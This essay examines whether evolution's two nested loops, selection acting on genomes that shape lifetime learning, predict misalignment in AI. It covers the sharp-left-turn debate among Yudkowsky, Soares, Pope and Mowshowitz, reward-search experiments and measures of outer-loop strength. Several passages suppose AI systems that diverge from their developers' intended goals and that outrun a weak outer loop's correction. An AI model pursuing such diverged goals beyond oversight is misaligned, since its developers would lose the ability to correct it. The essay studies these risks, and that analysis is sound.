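# AI settings in which a weak outer training loop shapes an inner learner

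## Evolution, lifetime learning and ordinary AI training

In bi-level optimization, one learning process runs inside another. An outer loop sets the conditions, an inner learner learns under them for a while, and the outer loop then scores the outcome and adjusts the conditions for the next round. Human evolution is the standard natural example. Natural selection, the outer loop, altered genomes over many generations, while each brain, the inner learner, acquired its skills and tastes within one lifetime. Selection did not act on these skills and tastes directly, and people ended up wanting many things that do nothing to spread their genes.

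Writers on AI safety disagree about whether that history is a warning for artificial intelligence. Some think the human case is irrelevant because developers usually train an AI system by adjusting it directly, with no second learner in between. But the two-level arrangement may return in four settings: networks trained to learn new tasks, learned optimizers, agents that keep learning during long tasks, and AI systems that design or train other AI systems. Judging these settings requires some understanding of how ordinary training works and how evolution differed from it.

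### Weights, gradient descent and reward

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. A connection's weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador writes in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that about N² weights, plus one threshold per unit, are enough to specify a fully connected network of N units.

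Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives an input, such as a photograph, and gives an answer, and a formula (the loss) turns the size of the error into a single number L. Gradient descent then computes, for each weight w, how L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

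Here η sets the size of the step. Every weight gets its own correction at every step, and a training run takes many steps. When nobody can supply correct answers, as in a game, developers use reinforcement learning. The program acts and receives a reward, a number that measures success, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

Both cases are direct training, because the corrections go to the same weights that produced the behaviour. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* with a program that learns to play Pac-Man, in which a learning algorithm edits a playing algorithm that chooses the moves. Byrnes matches the genome with the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning with the whole training run, and the thinking adult with the finished Pac-Man player. He prefers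 this to matching gradient descent with natural selection and the trained network with the brain, which the program's two layers might suggest because evolution also has two. In his matching, natural selection has no counterpart inside the machine because the engineers do its job.

### The two loops of human evolution

Zador describes two nested optimization processes in animals, an evolution loop that acts across generations and a learning loop that acts within one lifetime. The outer criterion (C) is reproductive fitness, which selection acts on only through the number of offspring an individual leaves. The brain instead learns from hunger, pain, pleasure and errors in predicting sensory input. These signals change the connections between neurons and together make up the inner objective (F). In the ancestral environment, F and C were mostly aligned, because animals that enjoyed sugar and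 sex tended to leave offspring.

Selection can influence F only through the genome, which Zador calculates is far too small to list all the brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, which can hold at most about one gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection among 10¹¹ candidates takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador calls the genome at least six orders of magnitude too small, although his figures give a factor of about half a million. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-authored, counts only the cortex and puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude.

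The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of all their possible connections takes about 90,000 bits (times a small factor for the strengths), and its genome could carry up to 200 million. The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, but it can set starting conditions and rules, such as which kinds of cell connect, how connections change with experience, and what feels good. This limit is called the genomic bottleneck.

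A small genome can still encode abilities that are present at birth. Shuvaev and colleagues took a network of about 600,000 weights that had learned to read handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy, and trained a much smaller "genomic" network, with about 2,000 parameters, to generate those weights. The generated network scored 94 percent before any training of its own, and still scored 79 percent when the weights were compressed more than a thousandfold. A small genome can therefore pass on much of a trained network's ability, as long as the task stays the same from one generation to the next. When the task changed from digits to pictures of clothing, the inherited weights slightly slowed learning, though in a deeper network trained on colour photographs, the inherited early layers helped with a related task.

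*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) compares the direct and indirect routes on tests of working memory. In the direct version, the error signal changed the connections between a network's modules, while in the indirect version it changed only a small generator that produced those connections. Both versions learned the tasks. As the tasks got harder, the direct version needed more trainable parameters, and their number grew with the square of the module size, while the generator stayed nearly the same size.

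Both experiments reproduce the narrow channel but leave out another limitation of natural selection. Their outer loops used gradient descent, which calculates a separate correction for every parameter of the artificial genome. Natural selection's only feedback is the number of offspring, once a generation, and that number does not show which of the many things an animal learned affected it.

### The argument from evolution

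In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, and Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, drew a warning from this history. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They observed that selection optimized the ancestors of modern humans very strictly for reproductive fitness and nothing else. When humans later became generally intelligent, their abilities extended to problems that no ancestor had faced, including landing on the Moon, but their adherence to reproductive fitness did not extend in the same way.

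Soares writes that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, since they cannot reason about genetic fitness. When humans became able to reason about it, they still did not begin to eat and mate for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they resist anyone who proposes to take away their enjoyment of food. Yudkowsky adds that, by his rough dating, this break with fitness had still not come when farming began, some 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. It came later, with contraception and other new technology, and far too fast for natural selection to respond.

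Yudkowsky explains why abilities would carry over to new situations and goals would not. In his account, a false belief leads to failed predictions, and any outer loop that rewards success will tend to correct it. A goal that merely coincides with the loop's criterion in the situations met so far causes no failures, so nothing corrects it until the situations change. Soares similarly argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a capable system learns them from almost any starting point, but nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its makers intended. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment (its adherence to what its developers intended) does not.

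Yudkowsky foresaw the objection that gradient descent suffers less from an information bottleneck than evolution did. He answered that people who raise it ignore the only observed case in which an outer optimization loop produced a general intelligence, and that alignment failed in that case. His answer relies on that one case and does not explain why the bottleneck should not matter. According to the essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, he and Nate Soares make the argument again in the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay proposes animal breeding as a closer analogy for AI training.

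### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope gave the most detailed answer in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He attributes humans' sudden leap to a specific cause and argues that AI development lacks that cause.

He begins with an ordinary animal species. The members of a generation learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of learning steps between them. When they die, all of that learning is lost, and only a slight shift in the balance of genes remains. In humans, however, each generation passes some of what it has learned to the next through culture before it dies. This transfer of learned results to later learners without going through the genome may be called carry-over.

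Pope then estimates how much this changes. Suppose, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Suppose further that only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. Then

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{9}}{10^{4}} \approx 10^{5}$$

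and culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The estimate treats one brain update as worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody has measured (Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably the better ones). It has a lot of room for error, however. On these assumptions the share that survives would have to fall below one part in a billion before genes could keep pace.

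Pope concludes that brains had been improving smoothly and that the leap did not come from a sudden large improvement in their ability to learn. On this account, billions of times more effort had gone into learning within lives than into changing genomes, but nearly all of the results were lost, so any species able to save a fraction of them would quickly pull ahead. Soares had mentioned the invention of culture as a common objection to his argument but had chosen not to pursue it.

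Pope argued that AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and what the model learns stays in its weights. He doubted that OpenAI spent as much computation in total on tuning GPT-4's design as it did on the final run. Each new model does start from scratch, but it also uses several times more computation than the last, so even a perfect method of reusing the old models' training would add comparatively little.

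From this he derives what a developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn by the same mechanism as the human one:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose loss function makes no mention of human values or objectives.
2. Give that inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

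The human brain fits the description. Its reward circuitry contains no term for genetic fitness, the brain updates about a billion times for every evolutionary update, and natural selection does not correct people while they are learning the wrong thing. Pope thinks no sane developer would copy this arrangement, even one who cared only about capability. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars exploded because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other car makers have nothing to learn.

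### Sudden abilities and diverging values

Pope's essay makes two separate claims. The first is that the human leap in capabilities gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI. The second is that the gap between what people want and what would maximize their genetic fitness gives no reason to expect a similar gap in values between AI systems and their developers.

Pope's case for the claim about values depends on what counts as training. He argues that every person learns from birth, through rewards and prediction errors, in whatever environment he or she is born into. Someone who grows up among supermarkets is therefore a new training run on new data, and different data produce different habits. On this basis he rejects the view that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and that contraception is a failure that appeared when they moved to the modern one. An AI model that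 behaved well in training and badly in use would be a different case, because the same trained system would be meeting new inputs. His earlier *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes a related point about ice cream. Ice cream did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not penalize the taste for it, whereas developers can penalize a model for the particular thing they do not want.

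The claims also depend on different parts of his list. A leap in capabilities needs both the enormous imbalance between inner and outer optimization and some way for learned results to start accumulating. Divergence, in which an inner learner competently pursues results that score badly on C, needs neither. An inner learner with a faulty objective and no supervision could drift from the criterion even if it took only a thousand steps for each step of the outer loop. A system might therefore diverge from its criterion as humans did without repeating their rapid gain in capabilities.

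Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, criticized this weakness in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asked why the ratio had to be billions, when it would be enough for the inner optimizer to be better at the relevant things, and why it should matter whether anybody created it deliberately. In his view, the outer loop only has to be too weak to keep control, not absent. Pope replied in the comments that he had listed the conditions for a sharp left turn with the same mechanism as the human one, not for misalignment in general. That is a fair defence of the list, but it also limits the list's use, because a system that meets none of the three conditions could still go wrong in another way.

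### What one understood case is worth as evidence

Mowshowitz's broader objection is to the word "no" in Pope's title. Pope holds that once we understand the mechanism behind the human leap and see that it does not apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution in AI forecasts altogether. Mowshowitz replies that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, since the mechanisms never match exactly. He argues that if civilization had taken millions of years of gradual progress to arrive, and people consciously strove to maximize their genetic fitness, anyone would find that reassuring about AI, so what we actually observe must be at least somewhat bad news.

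Pope put his side in terms of probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that optimization processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns, and let E be the human one. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

On Pope's reading of Soares, E would be almost impossible without G, so the last fraction is huge and the human case is strong evidence. Pope thinks culture and wasted learning would have produced E anyway, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change. Pope considers Mowshowitz's imaginary world close to impossible. If it were real, it would overturn nearly everything he believes about how optimizers gain capabilities, and his forecast would depend on whatever theory replaced those beliefs.

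Mowshowitz and Pope disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent confident that Pope's mechanism was enough to produce the human leap, and thinks that otherwise the leap would have required G. Then P(E | not G) is 0.8, the fraction is 1.25, and the odds on G rise by a quarter. Mowshowitz is right that this is some evidence for G, and Pope is right that it falls far short of the proof that the argument from evolution seemed to offer. The size of the update depends on confidence in Pope's account of the human leap, which has critics. Byrnes (2025), for example, thinks in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that the transmission of ideas is only part of the story. The calculation also applies only to the sharp left turn. On values, Pope calls the near-total mismatch between human wants and genetic fitness an easily predicted consequence of bi-level optimization. If that is correct,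 the human case is informative about any AI system with the same structure.

### Four settings where the structure may return

Pope was writing about training as developers practised it in 2023, and he knew of exceptions. In meta-learning, an outer loop adjusts a network so that it becomes good at learning, and scores the network only after it has had some practice at a new task. The score therefore depends on the results of learning, as fitness does. However, the imbalance in computation between the two loops is modest. Pope cites a well-known method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer one, and a later study that removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. Byrnes regarded the meta-learning he had seen as a way of adjusting a few settings in a human-designed algorithm.

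Learned optimizers resemble a genome more closely than gradient descent does. A learned optimizer replaces the human-written update rule of gradient descent with one produced by training, which is then used to train other networks. A fairly small set of numbers can govern how a much larger network learns, while the outer loop never sets the larger network's weights. If the rule favours something other than what the outer loop measures, the difference may appear only in runs longer than any the outer loop tried.

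An agent working on a long task can learn without any change to its weights by using the text and experience that accumulate in its input. This is called in-context learning, and the agent's developers may score the attempt only at the end. One reader commented under Pope's essay that very long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) on hard problems come close to meeting his conditions. A reply in the same thread named two differences from evolution. Training can update the model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its weights from one chain to the next, including whatever they represent about human values, so unlike a newborn animal it starts each task with what it has already learned.

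In the last setting, an AI system produces some or all of the design, code or training data for a successor. The outer loop may do little more than score each finished successor on a benchmark, leaving much of what the earlier system contributed unexamined. Learning can also carry over, because one system can put what it has learned directly into the next system's training data. Pope thinks AI-driven research could lead to very fast progress but is a poor analogy for the human leap, while Mowshowitz considers it highly analogous to people working out how to teach other people.

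## How the inner objective comes to differ from the outer criterion

Pope's reasons for expecting bi-level optimization to produce a mismatch between F and C are easier to follow with the two loops written out. The outer loop looks for the setting φ that gives the highest average score:

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\left[\,C(w_T, e)\,\right]$$

The weights w_T in this score come from an inner learner that has taken T steps of its own:

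$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w F_\phi(w_t, e), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$$

Here φ stands for whatever the outer loop can adjust, such as genes or the numbers that define a reward function. Each lifetime takes place in an environment e from a range of environments p, and 𝔼 averages over that range. The learner begins with weights w₀, which may be random or depend partly on φ, and has weights w_t after t steps. The second formula is gradient descent with the sign reversed, because F here is a reward to increase, not an error to reduce. A brain uses some other rule, but the argument does not depend on which rule the learner uses.

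C appears only in the first formula and F only in the second. During its T steps, the learner gets information about C only through F, and the outer loop gets only the score. Nothing in the formulas requires F to resemble C. If two quite different reward functions produce learners with equal scores, the outer loop has no basis for choosing between them. The formulas also don't constrain how the learner will behave after step T or in an environment outside p.

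Pope gave a machine version of this arrangement in a comment under his essay. It is a search for a reward function, in four steps:

1. Start a population of models from random weights.
2. Train them with the current reward function F.
3. Score the trained models on C.
4. Change F so that it trains models to score higher on C, and repeat.

What the models learn to pursue then depends on whether F rewards them for doing well on C or only for things that usually accompany doing well. If F rewards only those things, new models trained on the same F in a new environment will learn to pursue them even if they no longer lead to doing well on C. Pope explained that the first of his three conditions for a human-style leap, an inner loss function that doesn't mention human values, refers to F, not to the values a trained model ends up with.

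### Why F is rarely a copy of C

Pope argues that the obvious precaution, making the inner objective the same as the outer criterion, would fail for reproductive fitness. Nobody can measure an organism's fitness during its life, only estimate it afterwards from its descendants. A reward based on that estimate would come very rarely, and so long after the acts that led to it that the brain could hardly learn which ones to repeat. Natural selection instead produced brains that reward the precursors of offspring, such as sex, which come more often and sooner after the behaviour that leads to them.

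Engineers call this technique reward shaping, and it can go wrong for them too. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (University of Michigan, 2011), describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a small bonus for travelling in the right direction but no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong one, so the program rode in circles and never reached the goal.

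In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. If R is the original reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, the new reward R′ must have the form

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any fixed score for situations, such as nearness to the goal, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. A cyclist who approaches the goal gains Φ and loses it again on riding away, so a full lap earns nothing extra. Bonuses of this form leave the best behaviour exactly as it was, though they may help the learner find it sooner.

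The rewards that evolution built into animals do not have this form. The pleasure of a meal, for example, is not taken back when a person leaves the table. The effect of safe shaping bonuses also fades, because they act like a better first guess that later learning overwrites. In contrast, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an animal's rewards for exploring and playing last as long as its rewards for food. An evolved reward of this sort changes what the animal is learning to get, as well as speeding up the pursuit of C.

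### Searching for the best reward

About a year earlier, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ran a search much like Pope's on a very small scale. They defined the optimal reward function as the one whose learners reach the highest average fitness over a range of environments. They looked for it by simulating many lifetimes with each reward function on a long list. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation.

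In one test, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ended its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst had a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step. The corners holding food and water changed from one environment to the next, so the agent had to learn the route each time. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst.

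The best reward function penalized thirst, although thirst was not part of the fitness measure. A hungry agent lost 0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and 0.01 if it was not. All the reward functions that outperformed the best one without a thirst term included some penalty for thirst, and performance was highest when a hungry agent's penalties with and without thirst differed by 0.04. But some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agents drank far more than they needed and ate too little.

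The second test separated reward from fitness more sharply. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid, and a closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but food appeared only in the second half, so the agent could not gain any fitness in the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions made opening a box worthwhile in itself. Under it, a hungry agent lost 0.05 per step, but only 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they already knew where to go and what to do, whereas agents rewarded only for eating could only then start learning.

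In the first half of its lifetime, the agent worked hard at opening boxes, which had no immediate value under C. The habit was useful only because food came later in every lifetime that the search had scored. If the food had never come, the reward would still have kept the agent opening boxes.

These results weaken one of Pope's reasons for expecting AI to avoid the human mismatch. He notes that developers can put far more into a reward function than evolution could, including a direct estimate of the thing they care about. In both of these worlds, C was easy to measure, and the candidate rewards included one that gave the agent its fitness in the same step it earned it. The search selected a different reward because the same learner collected more fitness with it. Pope's main reason is that human values are already the kind of thing that learning from shaped rewards produces, since that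 is how people came to have them. This suggests that some F could teach such values, but not that an outer loop scoring something else, such as a benchmark, would select that F.

### Rewards that compensate for a learner's limits

The follow-up by Singh and colleagues contains an extreme case that helps explain why a learner would do better at C when it learns from something other than C. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only from the same square. Each time the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned with a model of its world that it learned from experience, but the model treated the current view as the complete state of the world. It therefore kept predicting food in places the bird had just found empty.

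Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating caught 1.1 worms on average, while birds that moved at random caught 60.5. Birds with the best reward function caught 408.7. That function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not tried recently in the same place. The novelty reward kept the bird moving past corridors where its model wrongly predicted food, so a learner with an accurate memory would not have needed it.

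Sorg turned this observation into a general claim. He separated the designer's reward, which is used only to evaluate the agent, from the agent's reward, which guides its learning, and asked when the two should differ. If the designer could choose any program, with no limits on computation, the best program using the designer's own reward would be the best possible, so a different reward can help only when the agent falls short of that.

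To test the claim, he returned to the bird and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The bird could now see the worm from anywhere, but from the most distant square it had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. With no planning, it behaved randomly under any reward. With eight steps or more, rewarding only meals worked as well as any other reward. In between, a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

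The learner's limits can shape F in specific ways. In another of Sorg's worlds, a dark room lay on the direct route to the food, and the agent's model could not tell the room's two squares apart. Agents rewarded only for meals kept entering the room and coming out on the side they had entered. The best reward function penalized places where the agent's predictions had recently failed, and weighted that penalty more than three times as heavily as meals. Agents with this reward function took the longer way round and collected about six times as much food. Avoiding dark rooms was not part of the designer's goal, and it was useful only because the agent's model was defective.

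The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whose work is discussed by Sorg and by Singh and colleagues, had argued something similar about human tastes. In their account, a person who understood cause and effect perfectly would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants. For a person without that understanding, valuing intermediate things such as food and sex is an evolutionary advantage. They explain the fear of snakes in the same way. Someone may stay afraid after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, because people are bad at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal.

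### When the learner or its world changes

If F contains corrections for a learner's weaknesses, an improvement in the learner can make those corrections unnecessary. People now understand reproduction far better than their ancestors did, but they still have the rewards that suited ancestors who did not understand it. This explains more definitely why, as Soares observed, understanding genetic fitness did not make people pursue it. Their knowledge made them better at getting what F rewards, and nothing in F directed them towards C.

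In his planning experiment, Sorg searched for a new reward at every planning depth, so the experiment does not measure how much damage an outdated reward would do. A developer can also search for a new reward each time a model improves, but natural selection was too slow to do this for humans.

A longer life alone can make F differ from C. In a world Sorg named Fish-or-Bait, the designer valued a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms was easy to learn. To eat a fish, the agent had to pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it, and use it as bait. Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

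An agent that lived for fewer than about 12,000 steps did not have time to learn to fish, and the best reward function gave it a small reward for worms and none for fish. With 12,000 to 25,000 steps, an agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best reward function gave a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish, the reverse of the designer's order. From 26,000 steps onward, the best reward function rewarded fish and penalized eating worms so that the agent would keep them as bait.

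Suppose an agent receives the reward function that was best for 25,000 steps and then lives longer than that. It keeps eating worms at the same steady rate while an agent with the other reward function overtakes it. The first agent is competent and has learned exactly what F rewards, but it avoids fish, which count most under C. Only T has changed. The outer loop chose correctly for the lifetimes it scored, because the aversion to fish raised the score within them.

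A change of environment does not always have this effect. Sorg tested the reward function from the dark room in a second world, where a powerful fan blew the agent away from its food and the agent's model again failed to predict the result. He also tested the second world's reward function in the dark room. Each transplanted reward function did as well or nearly as well as the one chosen for that world, and far better than rewarding meals alone. The penalty for failed predictions compensated for a weakness the agent had in both worlds. The two worlds were closely related, so this is modest evidence, but it shows that an F unlike C can remain useful in a place the outer loop never tested, provided the connection it relies on still holds there.

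### Inherited standards in a simulated population

In the experiments so far, a researcher wrote down the fitness formula and searched a list. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) instead simulated creatures living among plants, trees, walls and predators. They used no fitness formula, so births and deaths followed from what the creatures did.

Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The action network controlled its movements, and learning adjusted this network's inherited initial weights. The evaluation network converted what the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was. When the number rose after an action, learning made that action more likely. The evaluation network played the part of F. It stayed fixed during the creature's life, and selection could change it only between generations. A creature must have some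 fixed standard, because if it learned its own standard, it would need another one to learn it by.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlasted populations with only one of the two, but they published no code or statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt their simulated world as closely as they could and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping each at 2,000 steps.

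| Kind of population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination of evolution and learning did best again, but it beat learning alone by only 60 steps. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. In such short trials, then, most of the creatures' advantage came from learning, and an inherited standard added a little.

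In the 1992 study, Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population for much longer, until it died out. They attribute part of its long survival to the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that earlier generations had to learn gradually becomes inborn, because creatures whose inborn behaviour is closer to it have an advantage. They attribute part of its extinction to what they call shielding.

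The two-network design shows how one inherited part can shield another from selection. A creature born with good habits will usually survive whether or not its evaluation network is sound, so selection stops weeding out harmful mutations in that network. These errors can accumulate for many generations without visible harm, until creatures appear whose learning leads them away from the habits they were born with.

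In the formula, C constrains F only through F's effect on w_T. If the starting weights w₀ already produce good behaviour and learning has had little time to change them, a faulty F scores almost as well as a sound one. F can therefore deteriorate while the environment, the learner's abilities and the length of life all stay the same. Similarly, when a trained model starts each task with strong habits, a good score may reflect those habits more than what the model would learn if it kept learning. The 2,000-step trials of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo were too short to show whether shielding would also make their populations die out.

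### Whether two levels are necessary

A commenter on Pope's essay doubted that reward circuitry was needed to explain these failures, and would have expected similar ones if evolution had selected behaviour directly. The commenter compared the problem to drawing curves through a few data points. Many curves pass through every point but differ where there are no data. Selection on past performance cannot distinguish between them, and most of them are wrong somewhere else. Similarly, even with only one level of training, an agent that has always found its reward beside a door may have learned to seek either the reward or the door.

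A learner can also come to pursue the wrong objective when it is trained directly, without separate outer and inner levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines systems that learn from an ordinary reward and then face changed conditions, and warns that agents pursuing imperfect proxies may fail suddenly and catastrophically.

Pope replied that the comparison overlooks a difference in parameters, which specify behaviour fairly directly in an artificial network but mostly specify reward circuitry and tendencies to learn in a genome. He added that selecting behaviour directly would amount to repeated random search, which crudely approximates gradient descent and is equivalent to it under some simplifying assumptions. In his view, the way parameters translate into behaviour largely determines how a system generalizes, and evolution and ordinary AI training differ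 in this respect.

The commenter accepted that the two would generalize differently but thought this was irrelevant. Reassurance would require evidence that neural networks favour the harmless curves, and the commenter saw none. It is fair to ask for that evidence, because Pope's distinction explains why human evolution is poor evidence about directly trained networks but does not show that those networks generalize well.

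The second level does change how errors get corrected. When a directly trained agent goes wrong in new conditions, its developers can train it further on C in those conditions, and each step changes the weights that produced the mistake. An inner learner also keeps learning in new conditions, but it learns from F. If F no longer leads to C, further learning makes the learner better at the wrong thing, and the error lasts until the outer loop scores the result and changes F. The amount of harm depends on how soon and how precisely the outer loop can respond.

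## How to measure the strength of an outer loop

An outer loop can be weak in one respect and strong in another. Five questions separate the respects that matter for how soon, and how precisely, it can correct an inner learner:

1. How many steps does the inner learner take between one outer update and the next?
2. How much information does each outer update carry?
3. Can the outer loop change what the learner has learned, or only the conditions from which the next learner starts?
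4. Can it observe a run and intervene before the run ends?
5. When the run ends, does the learning disappear or pass to the next run?

The fifth question, whether the learning lasts, matters for mistakes as well as skills. If the learning disappears, the learner's mistakes disappear with it, although a faulty F will produce them again in the next learner. If the learning lasts, mistakes accumulate along with skills.

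In 2025 a contributor to the debate over the sharp left turn proposed the name "optimization slack" for the leeway an inner learner has before the outer loop corrects it. The term covers gaps in time, information and causation between learning and feedback. Human brains had enormous slack, while a model whose developers rate every answer has little. The contributor suggested counting the computations a system performs between rewarded actions, but did not define a unit of slack. A single number would be hard to interpret, because the answers to the five questions can vary independently. Agreeing on a number would not end the dispute either, because someone who shares Yudkowsky's and Soares's worries could accept that developers leave little slack and still doubt that they can or will use their control well.

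### A slow loop as a backstop

Even a very weak outer loop can be useful. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes many systems as a pair of loops. The outer loop is slow and wasteful but measures what ultimately matters, while the inner loop learns quickly but may pursue the wrong goal. For example, a company's managers can plan with any method and any internal target, such as the number of daily users, but the company will eventually go bankrupt if it never makes a profit. Bankruptcy gives only one bit of feedback on billions of decisions and doesn't show which decision was at fault. Over many companies, though, good decisions become more common among the survivors.

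Gwern's example from AI is a 2018 DeepMind experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, who trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within a match, each agent learned from points for events such as taking a flag. Points came often, but an agent could collect many and still lose. After each set of matches, an outer loop replaced the less successful agents with altered copies of better ones, and the alterations included changes to the agents' internal rewards. Wins were too rare to teach the agents much directly, but the outer loop could use them to remove reward schemes that had led agents to play badly.

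On this account divergence should be temporary, because a learner that has gone wrong will eventually score badly on C and the outer loop will abandon it. This requires other learners that can replace it and that survive its failure. The successful ones must also be able to copy themselves accurately. Gwern argues that companies cannot do this, which is why bankruptcy removes bad companies without making the average one much better. The correction may also come late, since a large company such as Sears can take decades to fail. Finally, the outer criterion must be hard to cheat. Gwern considers bankruptcy uncheatable in the long run, but a benchmark score may not be.

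### Information per generation

The second of the five questions has the most natural unit, the bit. One bit of information is enough to rule out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple example: if a couple has 16 children and only 2 reproduce, selection has halved the possibilities three times, which is 3 bits. The essay estimates roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals, shared among all the genetic variants under selection in the population.

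The neuroscientist Robert Worden published a similar limit in 1995. According to his restatement in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), the design information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow in the long run by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair. The brain's share would be less than 1 bit per generation. Worden expects real evolution to be much slower. In his example, an improvement that needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20 percent spreads in ten stages over about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation.

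The geneticist Motoo Kimura had also arrived at about 1 bit per generation. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. He equated the information gained when a gene variant takes over a population with the number of selective deaths this requires. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), that relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when parents' genes recombine.

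The physicist David MacKay obtained a far higher figure in 1999 because his model includes recombination. In the model, a genome consists of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Children inherit a mixture of their parents' bits, so their fitness varies by roughly √G. Discarding the less fit half therefore raises average fitness by a similar amount in every generation, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 10⁸ bits. Worden objects that the effects of genes do not add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so a single faulty gene can cancel the benefit of many good ones.

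Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that covers populations with and without recombination. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. The gain in one generation, ΔD, satisfies

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,v$$

where N is now the size of the population, k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 in asexual reproduction, and v measures, in bits, how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are. This allows up to N times more than the early limits did, but only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection spends much of its effort on making a variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result.

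For an effective population of 10,000 and a modest v of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could have specified a tenth of the human genome's capacity in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed.

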